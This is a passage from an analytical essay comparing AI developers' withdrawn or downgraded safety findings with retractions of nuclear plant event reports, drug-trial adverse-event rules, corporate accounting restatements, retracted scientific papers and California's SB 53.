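The timing of the changes is weaker evidence than it seems, because an honest company would also discover most of its drafting mistakes as its models approached the threshold. Nobody has much reason to ask whether "double" refers to productivity or progress while both are years away. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. If the mistakes were random, some corrections should have made the threshold for automated research easier to cross. Instead, Anthropic removed the lower level in February, rejected the easier reading in April and ruled out another possible way of crossing the threshold in July. Each decision is defensible, and the April one has good support in the text. Together they look more like what Mowshowitz predicts than like unrelated corrections, though three changes are too few to be sure.

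A better test may come soon. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose this possibility that it doesn't have when writing a voluntary risk report. As of early December 2026, Anthropic is not known to have declared that it has crossed the threshold. If it does so under the July wording, it will have accepted an unfavorable result under its own rule. If it rewrites the definition first, the explanation that early drafts were poor will be much harder to believe.

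## Withdrawn and downgraded safety reports at nuclear plants and in drug trials

US nuclear plants routinely retract safety reports through an established regulatory procedure. A plant's operator must phone the regulator within hours of certain faults, often before its engineers have had time to analyse them. Some of these reports turn out to be unnecessary, and the operator retracts them. In drug trials, a doctor and a drug company each judge whether the drug harmed a patient, and the law specifies what happens when they disagree.

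### Reporting first and analysing later

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the deadlines in its rule 10 CFR 50.72, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. An operator has one hour to report that it has declared an emergency, four hours to report an unplanned emergency shutdown, and eight hours to report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. For most of these events, a separate rule also requires a written report within 60 days of discovery.

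The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, a 2013 manual for applying both rules, tells operators to report a problem if they are still unsure after using their engineering judgement. The 60 days generally start when a technician first sees the problem, even if an engineer takes weeks to evaluate it. Operators therefore report with little evidence and expect to learn more later.

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* gives averages for each kind of non-emergency report from 2000 to 2022. These add up to about 3.6 reports per reactor per year, including those that operators later retracted. The NRC acknowledges that short deadlines lead to some reports that operators later retract. It also says retractions have become less common for the kinds of report it wants to abolish, but it gives no retraction rates.

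Operators also decide not to report many events. One commenter quoted in the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) estimated that each operator makes 30 to 40 such decisions a year. These decisions produce no public notice, so an operator that wanted to play down its faults could attract less attention by not reporting an event than by retracting a report.

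### Who may retract, and on what grounds

The rule does not mention retraction. Under the guidelines, which are not legally binding, an operator can retract its report by phoning the NRC's operations centre again and explaining why. There is no deadline, although the NRC expects the call soon after the operator finishes its review. The guidelines do not require the operator to get permission first.

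An operator that retracts a report should give "sound, logical" reasons. If it first reported that equipment was inoperable, it should explain why it changed its mind and how the change affects the duty to report. The NRC keeps the original phone report in its database with the retraction. Withdrawn written reports are harder to trace because the operator cancels them by letter and the NRC removes them from its database, though it files the letter with the original.

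The guidelines include one retraction that the NRC considered justified and one that it rejected. In the first, a plant checked its fuel for leaks during a shutdown and found 4 confirmed leaks and 12 possible ones, which it had tested only once. It reported the damage because it seemed widespread. Further tests and an evaluation with the fuel's supplier traced the suspicious readings to radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel. The plant discussed this with the NRC's regional office and retracted the report. It had new measurements and a specific explanation for the old ones, and it did not deny the 4 confirmed leaks.

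In the second case, both pumps that circulate water through a reactor stopped, and the staff shut the reactor down, as the plant's written procedure required. Operators do not have to report shutdowns that are part of a "pre-planned sequence", and this operator retracted its report because it believed the event was not reportable. NRC staff disagreed, because having a written procedure for responding to a breakdown does not make the breakdown planned. After discussion, the operator agreed that the event was reportable. Nobody had disputed the facts, only how the rule applied to them. Like OpenAI in its dispute over misalignment safeguards, the operator had read the rule in a way that removed an obligation, but here a regulator challenged the reading.

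### The failed valve at Fermi 2

The NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 31, 2025* (2025) describes a case at the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan. On 12 November 2025, with the reactor at full power, staff were testing a system that pumps water into the reactor during an accident when one of its valves failed to open at 12:50 p.m. The plant has only one such system, so the operator treated the failure as a possible loss of a safety function. The operator phoned the NRC at 7:14 p.m., within the eight-hour limit, and said that another cooling system was still working.

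On 30 December, 48 days after the failure, the operator retracted the report. Its engineers had concluded that the system could have done its job with the valve stuck closed. The event had therefore never been reportable, and the operator did not have to submit the written report that would have been due around 11 January.

The NRC left the original text online under a banner in capital letters announcing the retraction. Below it, the NRC printed the operator's explanation, the time of the call, and the names of the caller and the official who took the call. The notice also records that the operator told the NRC's resident inspector, who works at the plant, about the failure and the retraction.

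The operator never disputed that the valve failed. It changed its judgement of whether the failure mattered, which is reasonable when the first report is due within eight hours and the analysis takes weeks. But the public explanation gives only the conclusion of that analysis, without calculations or an account of how the system would have functioned without the valve, so an outside reader cannot check it. A resident inspector is much better placed to examine the valve and question the engineers, but the notice does not record whether the inspector did.

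Even the resident inspector learns of such events partly through custom. The NRC noted in 2021 that it does not require operators to contact the inspector about them, and that inspectors are not always immediately available. Operators who have already discussed an event with an inspector must still make the formal report.

An operator can also retract part of a report. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 13, 2026* (2026) includes an event at the River Bend plant in Louisiana, where the operator had reported that emergency power equipment had started up and that a cooling system was inoperable. After investigating, the operator withdrew the second claim but not the first, and readers can see this in the entry.

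### Fewer early reports, fewer visible retractions

The NRC has since weakened the duty to make reports like the one at Fermi. *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002, Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations* (Pham, 2026), dated 10 February 2026, told staff not to cite operators for failing to make several kinds of phone report, including this one. The NRC had already proposed abolishing these reports, and Pham justified the memo by citing government orders to reduce burdens on energy producers and the lack of adverse effect on safety. The memo was due to expire on 23 November 2026, or earlier if new rules abolished the reporting duties.

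The memo did not cover the written reports due within 60 days. But if the operator at Fermi had not phoned, and had spent the same 48 days concluding that the failure did not matter, it would not have owed a written report either. The public might then never have learned about the valve or the operator's change of mind. Dropping unnecessary early reports saves work, but it also means that companies correct their mistakes internally, where outsiders cannot see the first judgement.

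### The doctor's judgement and the company's

A drug trial usually has a sponsor, often the drug's maker, and investigators, the doctors who treat the patients. When a patient has a heart attack or another serious medical problem, the investigator must promptly tell the sponsor and give an opinion on whether the drug may have caused it. The sponsor then makes its own assessment. If the problem is serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug, the sponsor must report it to the regulator within 15 days, or within 7 if it was fatal or life-threatening.

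The sponsor has an interest in deciding that its drug was not to blame. Under the European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, the investigator's opinion that the drug may have caused the harm "shall not be downgraded by the sponsor". The sponsor may take a more serious view than the investigator, but if it takes a milder one, it must still send the report with both opinions in it.

The US rule, 21 CFR 312.32, gives the sponsor more say. An event counts as serious if either the investigator or the sponsor thinks it is, but the sponsor decides whether there is enough evidence that the drug caused it to require a rapid report. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reasons that an investigator sees only a few patients, while the sponsor can compare cases from every hospital in the trial.

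Suppose 1,000 patients in a trial take a new drug and 1,000 take an older one. An investigator suspects that the new drug caused one patient's heart attack, which would be an unexpected effect. The sponsor knows that 10 patients on the new drug and 11 on the older one have had heart attacks. In Europe, the sponsor must report the case but can add that it disagrees with the investigator. In the US, the sponsor can conclude that nothing suggests the drug was responsible and not send a rapid report.

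Suppose there were 25 heart attacks among patients on the new drug and 10 among those on the old one, and every investigator blamed the patient's age. The European ban on downgrading would not help, because no investigator had suspected the drug. The US rule requires a sponsor to report an event when a comparison of the groups shows that it is more common on the drug. The US rule is therefore better for finding a pattern that no individual doctor could see, although the European rule is better for preserving a suspicion that the sponsor would like to dismiss.

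The European approach also produces more reports of little value, because an investigator who is unsure can easily write "possibly related". American sponsors have often over-reported too. Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, examined 160 rapid reports sent to the FDA's cancer office and judged only 22 informative. A regulator with thousands of weak reports may overlook the important ones, which is the best argument for letting someone filter them. The US rule gives that job to the sponsor, which has the most to lose from a report, but the investigator's opinion must stay in the trial's records, which FDA inspectors can examine.

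### Why regulators doubted the RECORD trial

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia by GlaxoSmithKline, was a widely used diabetes drug. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski combined the results of 42 trials in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug. The company's own trial, RECORD, followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years and found no overall increase in deaths or hospital admissions from heart disease. It did confirm that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart failure, which nobody seriously disputed.

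RECORD was an open-label trial, so the patients and their doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. A committee that did not know the treatments classified the possible heart attacks, strokes and deaths. But it could classify only the cases referred to it, and people who knew the treatments influenced which cases were referred. A doctor or company employee who believed in the drug might have been less likely to refer a patient with chest pain, even without meaning to distort the result.

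In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, a medical reviewer at the FDA, read patients' case records from RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. He found at least a dozen people on the drug whose apparently serious heart problems were missing from the trial's count, and concluded that the trial could not show that the drug was safe for the heart. That September, the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines, and European regulators suspended sales. The FDA also ordered the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, to have independent experts re-examine the trial.

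### The blind re-examination

Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute reevaluated the cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial. They looked for events and follow-up information that the original trial had missed, and reclassified the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which treatment each patient had received. They first applied the trial's own definitions and then newer ones from the FDA. Mahaffey and colleagues (2013) published the findings in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*.

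The table gives hazard ratios, which compare how often an event happened in the two groups. A ratio above 1 means the event happened more often with rosiglitazone than with the older drugs, and a ratio below 1 means it happened less often. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Original result | Re-examination, original definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
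| Cardiovascular death | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 0.90 (0.68–1.21), including deaths of unknown cause |
| Heart attack | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |

Under the FDA's newer definitions, the ratio for the combined outcome in the first row was 0.97. The number of patients with a heart attack rose by four in each group, from 120 to 128 in total, so the comparison barely changed. The results for death and stroke became slightly less favourable to rosiglitazone, but not enough to change the conclusion.

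In June 2013, 20 of the FDA's 26 advisers voted to relax or remove the restrictions. The FDA lifted most of them that November and ended the remaining special requirements in 2015.

The re-examination largely upheld the company's result, even though Marciniak had found troubling cases. A reviewer who searches a large trial for mishandled cases will probably find some, and they may not be typical. The Duke experts could determine whether the errors had biased the result because they rechecked both groups without knowing which answer would help the company.

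The Duke experts could not correct every weakness in the trial. If a doctor who knew which treatment a patient was receiving had never recorded the patient's symptoms, the experts might have had nothing to find. They also could not make the trial larger. The estimated effect on heart attacks still ranged from a 20% reduction to a 59% increase, so RECORD did not rule out the increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported. The re-examination provided good evidence that the company had not obtained a favourable result through misclassification, but weaker evidence that rosiglitazone was safe for the heart.

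### What carries over to AI

The NRC's page on the withdrawn Fermi report includes both the original report and the reason for withdrawing it. AI developers could record retractions the same way without any new science. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores in September 2026 without printing the old ones, and Anthropic deleted a footnote about an earlier safeguard from the Fable 5 card.

The NRC also anticipated that a company might avoid making an awkward finding. Operators must separately report information with significant implications for public safety, and the NRC warns that an operator "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant". The NRC can infer that an operator considered information significant from the steps the operator took to evaluate it. By that standard, Anthropic's precautionary protections for Opus 4 would be evidence of how seriously the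 company took the danger.

The European rule on downgrading is harder to apply to AI because it requires two people to judge the same case separately. An AI developer usually runs the test and interprets it alone. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic came closest to a second opinion, but METR worked under an agreement with the company, whereas the law requires the investigator in a drug trial to give an opinion.

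Nuclear and drug regulators also have inspectors with legal powers, and definitions that companies and officials have argued over for decades. Nuclear operators told the NRC that words such as "seriously" and "could" in its rule lead to "strenuous debates". But anyone present can see whether a valve opened, and doctors can diagnose most heart attacks from blood tests and heart tracings. No comparable measurement exists for whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon, so experts who reviewed the same test without knowing the developer's answer might disagree.

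The Duke experts relied on the records the trial had kept on each patient. AI developers can keep similar records, and a complete transcript of a test may show more of what happened than a hospital file does. But the developer holds the transcripts and controls access to the model, and an outsider who wants to repeat a test may find that the model is no longer available, as with the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

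The RECORD re-examination took almost three years from the FDA's order to publication, which is longer than most AI models stay in use. The FDA kept its restrictions on rosiglitazone in place throughout. An AI developer that retracts a finding of danger under its own safety framework can relax the safeguards before anyone outside has checked the retraction.

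## Error and misconduct in corrected accounts and retracted papers

Companies that correct their accounts and scientists who retract papers often say they made an honest mistake. Researchers have checked the stated reasons for hundreds or thousands of these corrections and retractions against other evidence, such as lawsuits and government investigations. Most corrections of company accounts have no known link to fraud, while most retractions of biomedical papers involve misconduct. In both fields, the people responsible for the original work usually help decide how to describe what went wrong, and they sometimes describe it more mildly than the facts support.

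### Restatements and quiet revisions

When a US listed company finds an error in its published accounts, it must decide whether the error is material. Under the Supreme Court's test, an error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought correcting it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. The test sets no fixed percentage, but Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal* gives 5% of earnings as a common rule of thumb. A smaller error can still be material if, for example, it let the company meet analysts' forecasts or increased the managers' pay.

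A company that finds a material error in its accounts must restate them, which means correcting and reissuing them. It must also notify the public promptly under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to announce important events. This duty arises once the board or an authorised officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts. According to SEC guidance, the auditor can also trigger the notice by reaching that conclusion.

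Some errors are too small to matter in any past year but too large to fix all at once. Suppose a company with a yearly profit of $50 million has overstated it by $1 million in each of the last six years. The error is 2% of any year's profit, but correcting all $6 million this year would cut this year's profit by 12%. The company may instead correct the earlier years' figures in its next regular report and disclose the error there. Accountants call this a revision, or a "little r" restatement, to distinguish it from the more prominent "Big R" kind. A revision doesn't require an Item 4.02 notice, so investors who don't read the report closely may miss it.

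Revisions have become much more common relative to formal restatements. *Assessing Materiality* (Munter 2022), a statement from the SEC's accounting office, reports that they rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. The total number of restatements fell every year from 2013 to 2020. Some people credit better auditing and internal controls, which would leave fewer large errors to correct.

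Munter's staff also saw companies argue for the answer they wanted. Some claimed that investors ignored the figures in question, so no error in them could be material. The staff rejected this argument because it could excuse almost any error. Others pointed out that their competitors had made the same mistake, or that a second error had cancelled out the first. Munter acknowledged that a formal restatement can hurt a company's share price, lead to lawsuits and cost executives part of their pay, but wrote that none of this should influence whether an error is judged material.

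### How often companies choose the quieter correction

Rachel Thompson, an accounting professor, tested whether companies were using revisions for errors that needed a formal restatement. She reports in *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that 45% of the revisions met at least one common criterion for materiality. The abstract of another version of the paper, Thompson (2019), gives about a third. Meeting one criterion does not prove that an error was material, since companies are supposed to weigh all the circumstances, but either figure leaves many doubtful cases.

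Thompson looked at companies that could reclaim executives' pay after a formal restatement but not after a revision. When these companies had a misstatement that met a materiality criterion, they used a revision 70.1% of the time, compared with 26.8% at companies without such a policy. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because companies could choose at the time whether to adopt a policy. But the link was stronger where more of the chief executive's pay depended on results, and where the error met fewer criteria, making it easier to call immaterial. Both patterns are to be expected if managers were protecting their pay.

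Investors eventually responded more to the error than to whether the company labeled its correction a revision or a restatement. Share prices fell more after revisions that met at least one criterion than after those that met none, but the difference appeared only over a month, not in the first three days. Once Thompson accounted for how many criteria an error met, investors' reactions to revisions and formal restatements did not differ significantly.

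Preeti Choudhary, Kenneth Merkley and Katherine Schipper studied 3,559 accounting corrections from October 2008 to December 2015 that managers had called immaterial. According to the University of Arizona (2021), they found that these corrections indicated possible problems with a company's audits or reporting at least as well as formal restatements did. The small fixes in an AI developer's change log could be similarly informative if the developer recorded them in enough detail to count and compare.

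The SEC can ask a company to explain why it considered an error immaterial, but it rarely does. Intelligize's *Companies Less Likely to Do “Big R” Financial Restatements* cites a study in which the SEC questioned 116 of more than 2,700 quietly corrected errors from 2009 to 2015, or about 4%. Companies have another reason to correct errors quietly, since Chung found in a law journal study that more prominent notices were associated with a higher risk of shareholder lawsuits.

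### Separating accounting errors from fraud

A restatement may correct a clerical mistake or expose a fraud. Accounting researchers call unintentional misstatements errors and intentional ones irregularities. In *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (2008), Hennes, Leone and Miller proposed a way to separate them using public information. They classified a restatement as an irregularity if the company described it with a word such as "fraud" or "irregularity", if the SEC or the Justice Department investigated, or if there was an independent investigation. They classified the rest as errors.

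Their cases came from a list of restatements kept by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The list for 2002 to 2006 was not available when they began, but Hennes and colleagues have since classified those cases by the same method and published the results.

Hennes and colleagues report that share prices fell by an average of 14% when a company announced an irregularity and 2% when it announced an error. Shareholders filed fraud lawsuits after most of the irregularities but after only one of the errors.

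These results support the method, but they do not show that every "error" was innocent. Investors and lawyers react to the same public signs of fraud that the researchers used to sort the cases. If a company hid a fraud well enough to avoid an investigation, the researchers would have counted it as an error, and the company would probably have seen a mild share-price reaction and no lawsuit. The method can therefore identify cases where the claim of a mistake is already in serious doubt, but it cannot confirm the claim in the others.

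Some executives also lose their jobs after restatements. Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues (2006), in *A Changing of the Guard*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs were more than twice as likely to leave after a material restatement as their counterparts at similar companies. Pupecki (2024), in *Restatements and their ripple effects insights*, reports a smaller gap for 2023, when 30% of restating companies changed their finance chief and 22% their chief executive, compared with 19% and 15% of other companies.

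These averages combine errors and irregularities, and Hennes and colleagues showed that separating them changes the conclusions about turnover over time. Suppose 60% of chief executives leave after an irregularity and 10% after an error. Overall turnover is 35% if half of all restatements are irregularities, but 15% if only a tenth are. A fall in the share of irregularities could therefore make boards seem more forgiving even if they treat fraud exactly as before.

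Karpoff and his co-authors found in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* that most events in restatement databases are unrelated to fraud. A company that blames a mistake for its restatement is therefore probably telling the truth, judging by the fraud that has been discovered. But restatement counts omit undetected misstatements, which *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* estimates using a model of chief executives' incentives.

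Some mistakes result from a deliberate choice to spend too little on preventing them. In *Accounting Restatements*, Gillette used late annual reports and spelling errors in them as signs that a company had neglected its accounting. Companies with fewer accounting resources were more likely to restate the following year. Controlling for those resources weakened the link between restatements and motives to misreport, especially in cases that other researchers had flagged as fraud, so some apparent fraud may be neglect. An AI developer can likewise sincerely regret an error that it would have caught if it had paid for more careful testing.

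### Taking back pay without proving fault

Because it is hard to prove what an executive intended, US law now recovers some of the gains from misstated accounts without requiring proof of intent. An older law required the chief executive and finance chief to repay bonuses after a restatement only if it resulted from misconduct. In 2010, Congress created a new recovery requirement without that condition, which the SEC implemented through Rule 10D-1. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) explains that executives must give up the excess pay "regardless of any fault". Grant Thornton notes that listed companies had until 1 December 2023 to adopt a policy.

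Suppose a chief executive earns a bonus of 1% of profit. The company reports a profit of $500 million and pays a bonus of $5 million, but later finds that the true profit was $400 million. The bonus should have been $4 million, so under the SEC rule the chief executive has to return $1 million, even if a junior employee caused the error and nobody in management knew. The rule applies to all current and former executive officers and covers incentive pay from the three financial years before the company had to restate its accounts. It also bars the company from reimbursing them for the loss.

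The SEC expects this to make executives more careful to avoid accidental errors and less tempted to make deliberate ones. But under this rule, an executive caught inflating profits loses only the extra pay. Because some executives escape detection and keep the money, fraud can still be profitable on average unless prosecutors or shareholders impose further penalties.

Thompson's findings suggest that recovering executives' pay also gives them a reason not to restate. The SEC therefore applied the rule to revisions as well as formal restatements. Mondaq quotes SEC economists who expected this to reduce the incentive to label an error as minor. Thompson's study predates the rule, so it cannot show whether the change worked. Managers may now also have more reason to argue that an accounting choice was not an error at all.

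The SEC proposed simpler disclosure of executive pay on 13 November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements remain in effect while the agency considers comments.

Rule 10D-1 works because a company can recalculate a bonus using the corrected profit. An AI developer that wrongly withdraws a finding of danger may gain several months of sales or a lead over a competitor, and those gains would be much harder to measure and return. But a bonus for launching a model on time would be easier to recover if the company later found that it should not have launched the model.

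### What retraction notices leave out

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice telling readers that the paper is no longer reliable. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, examined all 2,047 papers that PubMed, a database of biomedical research, listed as retracted on 3 May 2012. They began with the notices, then looked for other evidence, including news reports and the findings of the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency that oversees misconduct cases in federally funded research.

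"Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications" (2012) reviewed 2,047 retracted biomedical and life-science papers and attributed 67.4% of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3% to error. The misconduct was fraud or suspected fraud (43.4%), duplicate publication (14.2%) and plagiarism (9.8%). The other retractions had miscellaneous or unknown causes. The comparison between fraud and error is more relevant to AI safety findings, because plagiarism and duplicate publication are not usually attempts to pass off false data as true. Fraud or suspected fraud was about twice as common as error.

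The retraction notices alone would have understated fraud. Using additional evidence, Fang and colleagues reclassified 118 of the 742 retractions Steen had studied earlier (15.9%) from error to fraud. Some of the 742 were already classified as fraud, so the share of supposed errors that turned out to be fraud was higher. Across the full study, sources other than the notices changed the apparent cause of 158 retractions.

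In one of these cases, a notice attributed a paper's results to flaws "in methodological execution and data analysis". Harvard University investigated and found many instances of fabricated and falsified data. In another, the authors wrote that follow-up experiments had shown that one of their results about a protein was wrong. The Office of Research Integrity later found that the first author had knowingly picked an image that showed the desired result. The New York Times (2012) reported that Boris Cheskis, a scientist at the drug company Wyeth, and his colleagues retracted two papers because some data were "unreliable". The Office of Research Integrity later ruled that Cheskis had falsified figures.

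These notices reported that the results were wrong but not that the data had been fabricated. They could still be accurate, since fabricated data are unreliable. A developer could likewise report a real fault in a safety test without disclosing that it found the fault by checking selectively.

Authors often write the retraction notices for their own papers, and some are reluctant to incriminate themselves. The Scientist's *Fraud Breeds Retractions* mentions research by David Resnik showing that scientists disciplined for misconduct often blame error in their own accounts. Notices can also omit misconduct because journals frequently publish them before an investigation is over, and the Office of Research Integrity's investigations lasted more than 20 months on average. In 119 cases, the journal gave no reason for the retraction.

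### Newer counts of retractions

Researchers have reached very different totals depending on which papers they count and how they classify them. In the best-known earlier result, Nath and colleagues (2006) found the opposite of what Fang and colleagues did. They examined 395 retractions from 1982 to 2002 and attributed most to unintentional error, according to *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*. Fang and colleagues think such earlier studies underestimated misconduct because they relied on uninformative or misleading retraction notices.

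Three newer counts are smaller. *Correcting the literature* analyses 123 retraction notices, *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* covers 181 papers, and *Retractions in Rheumatology* covers 381 papers on joint and autoimmune diseases.

| Study | Retractions | Misconduct | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues | 395 | 27.1% | 61.8% |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,047 | 67.4% | 21.3% |
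| *Correcting the literature* | 123 | About 54%, adding fraud, plagiarism and overlapping publication | 26.0% |
| Latin American institutions | 181 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Rheumatology | 381 | 75.3% | 14.9% |

Like Fang and colleagues, the newer studies found that error is a less common cause of retraction than misconduct, but they define misconduct too broadly for their figures to show how often scientists lie about their data. The rheumatology study counted a paper even if misconduct was only one of several reasons for its retraction, and common problems included fake peer review and disputes over authorship. The Latin American study counted "unreliable data/results" as misconduct, although some of those papers may have contained honest mistakes.

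Notices have also improved in some journals. *Correcting the literature* found a clear reason in all but one of its 123 notices. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* covered 4,232 notices from many fields, of which 14% gave no reason. Of those that gave one, only 20% mentioned alleged research misconduct, while 42% cited questionable data or interpretations, a category that included both fraud and honest mistakes. Stated reasons are useful, but Fang and colleagues' work shows that readers still need other evidence to know whether those reasons are complete.

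### Why these rates do not apply to AI developers

The studies of retractions cover only papers that someone found to be faulty and a journal agreed to retract. Fang and colleagues name several papers that remained in the literature despite strong evidence of fraud. Many honest errors go unnoticed or lead to a correction instead of a retraction. The share of all faulty papers that result from honest error could therefore be higher or lower than 21.3%.

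A few prolific offenders also have a large effect on the totals. Fang and colleagues linked 889 papers to fraud or suspected fraud, and 390 of them came from 38 research groups with at least five retractions each. Discovering one fraudulent paper often leads investigators to check the author's other work. If each of those groups counted only once, there would be 537 cases of fraud and 437 of error, making fraud about 1.2 times as common as error instead of twice as common. This adjustment is rough, because some errors may also come from the same groups, but it shows that counting papers gives a different rate of fraud than counting people.

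Journals also took longer to retract fraudulent papers, 46.8 months on average, compared with 26.0 months for papers with errors. A count of only recent papers would therefore make honest error look more common than it is. The AI revisions of 2025 and 2026 are at most about a year and a half old, so the lack of proven misconduct among them is weak evidence that there was none.

AI developers also have different incentives from scientists and companies that correct their work. A scientist who retracts a paper loses a publication, and a company that restates inflated profits usually loses some of its market value. Both have a reason to call the error an honest mistake, because that makes the correction less damaging. An AI developer may welcome the chance to withdraw a finding of danger, so readers have more reason to suspect the decision to withdraw it than the original work. Studies of why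 scientists published bad results cannot measure how often self-interest drives such decisions.

A manager who calls an accounting error immaterial is more like a developer that conveniently downgrades its own safety finding, because the judgement brings an immediate benefit and depends on a flexible standard. Thompson's results are therefore more relevant to such downgrades than the retraction rates are, although they concern a choice between two kinds of correction and cannot give a rate for AI either. Anthropic's decision to raise its February risk rating was more like a restatement, since the company had to admit that it had given too favourable a picture of its safeguards. In such a case, a developer's account is open to the same doubt as a restating company's, because either may describe neglect or concealment as a simple mistake.

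## What AI law requires when a finding is withdrawn

A company listed in the US must promptly tell the public if it withdraws its accounts. California and the European Union, whose AI laws apply to the largest developers, have no equivalent rule for withdrawn safety findings. Their laws affect withdrawals indirectly, through rules on published policies, false statements, incidents and model classification. How much these laws constrain a developer depends on whether it must report the change, whether it can relax its safeguards immediately, who can demand the evidence, and what penalty it would face for falsely claiming an error.

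### Changing the framework first and justifying it later

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the capability thresholds they have chosen and how they test models against them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims.

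A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer raises its biology threshold on 1 March, so that one of its models no longer crosses it. The developer could loosen the model's filters that day and publish its reasons on 31 March, and nobody would have to approve them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", so the developer is also the first to judge whether it must publish a justification.

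The 30-day duty applies to changes in a developer's framework, not to changes in its findings. Moving a threshold would usually count, but correcting a score, blaming a faulty test, lowering a risk rating or reinterpreting an existing rule leaves the framework as it was. When OpenAI said in February that it had always meant its misalignment rule to be narrower, it was by its own account not modifying anything. A developer that wants to avoid the duty therefore has a reason to present a change as a clarification.

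Which document the developer changes also matters. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research three times in 2026, each time in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law in December 2025. Anthropic could argue that editing the voluntary policy does not trigger the 30-day duty unless it also makes a material change to the compliance framework.

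Developers have to report findings mainly when they release a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this summary, and the law does not expressly require the developer to correct it later. A developer that retracted a finding in June could leave its March system card unchanged until it released a new or substantially modified model.

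The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models used inside the company, normally every three months, with "written updates, as appropriate". State officials might learn of a retraction this way, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

### What the good-faith exception protects

SB 53 bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The law exempts a statement if the developer made it "in good faith" and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception in late amendments.

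When a developer retracts a finding, the exception for honest and reasonable statements applies separately to the finding and the retraction. If the original finding was honest and reasonable, the developer can admit that it was wrong without admitting that it broke the law. This protection is sensible, because otherwise a company's lawyers might advise it to leave known errors uncorrected. The retraction is also a statement about catastrophic risk, so if it is false or misleading, the exception covers it only if the developer was honest and reasonable in making it.

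The second condition matters most for selective checking. The invented developer described earlier averaged two tests, rechecked only the suspiciously high one and withdrew a correct finding. Its staff were sincere, and the marking errors they reported were real. California's attorney general could still argue that the announcement was misleading because it left out that the other test had not been rechecked, and that no reasonable evaluator would have relied on half a check. The developer could reply that rechecking surprising results is normal practice. No court is known to have decided how the exception applies to such a case, and the law does not specify who must prove that a statement was reasonable.

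The exception also covers only statements. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and that clause has no good-faith exception. A developer that sincerely but wrongly withdrew a finding could therefore be excused for the announcement but not for removing the safeguards. However, frameworks leave much to the developer's judgement. Where a framework calls for a "holistic judgment", as OpenAI's does, the attorney general would probably have to show that the company had skipped a required step or ignored a clear rule, not just that it reached the wrong conclusion.

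Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 listed manual vetting as a safeguard, but Anthropic had not vetted the contractors on its human feedback platforms. If the inaccuracy was material and the law covered the models, Anthropic's protection would depend on whether it was reasonable not to have checked those platforms. Anthropic closed the gap in April and corrected the rating in August. SB 53 bans "making" a false statement, but it does not specify whether a company makes one by leaving a report online after learning that part of it is wrong. No regulator is known to have raised the issue.

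The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. For a company earning $500 million a year, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. A court could count several violations, but the law gives no method for counting them. A developer that gained even a week of extra sales from a false retraction could earn more from it than it paid in penalties.

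### Incidents and insiders

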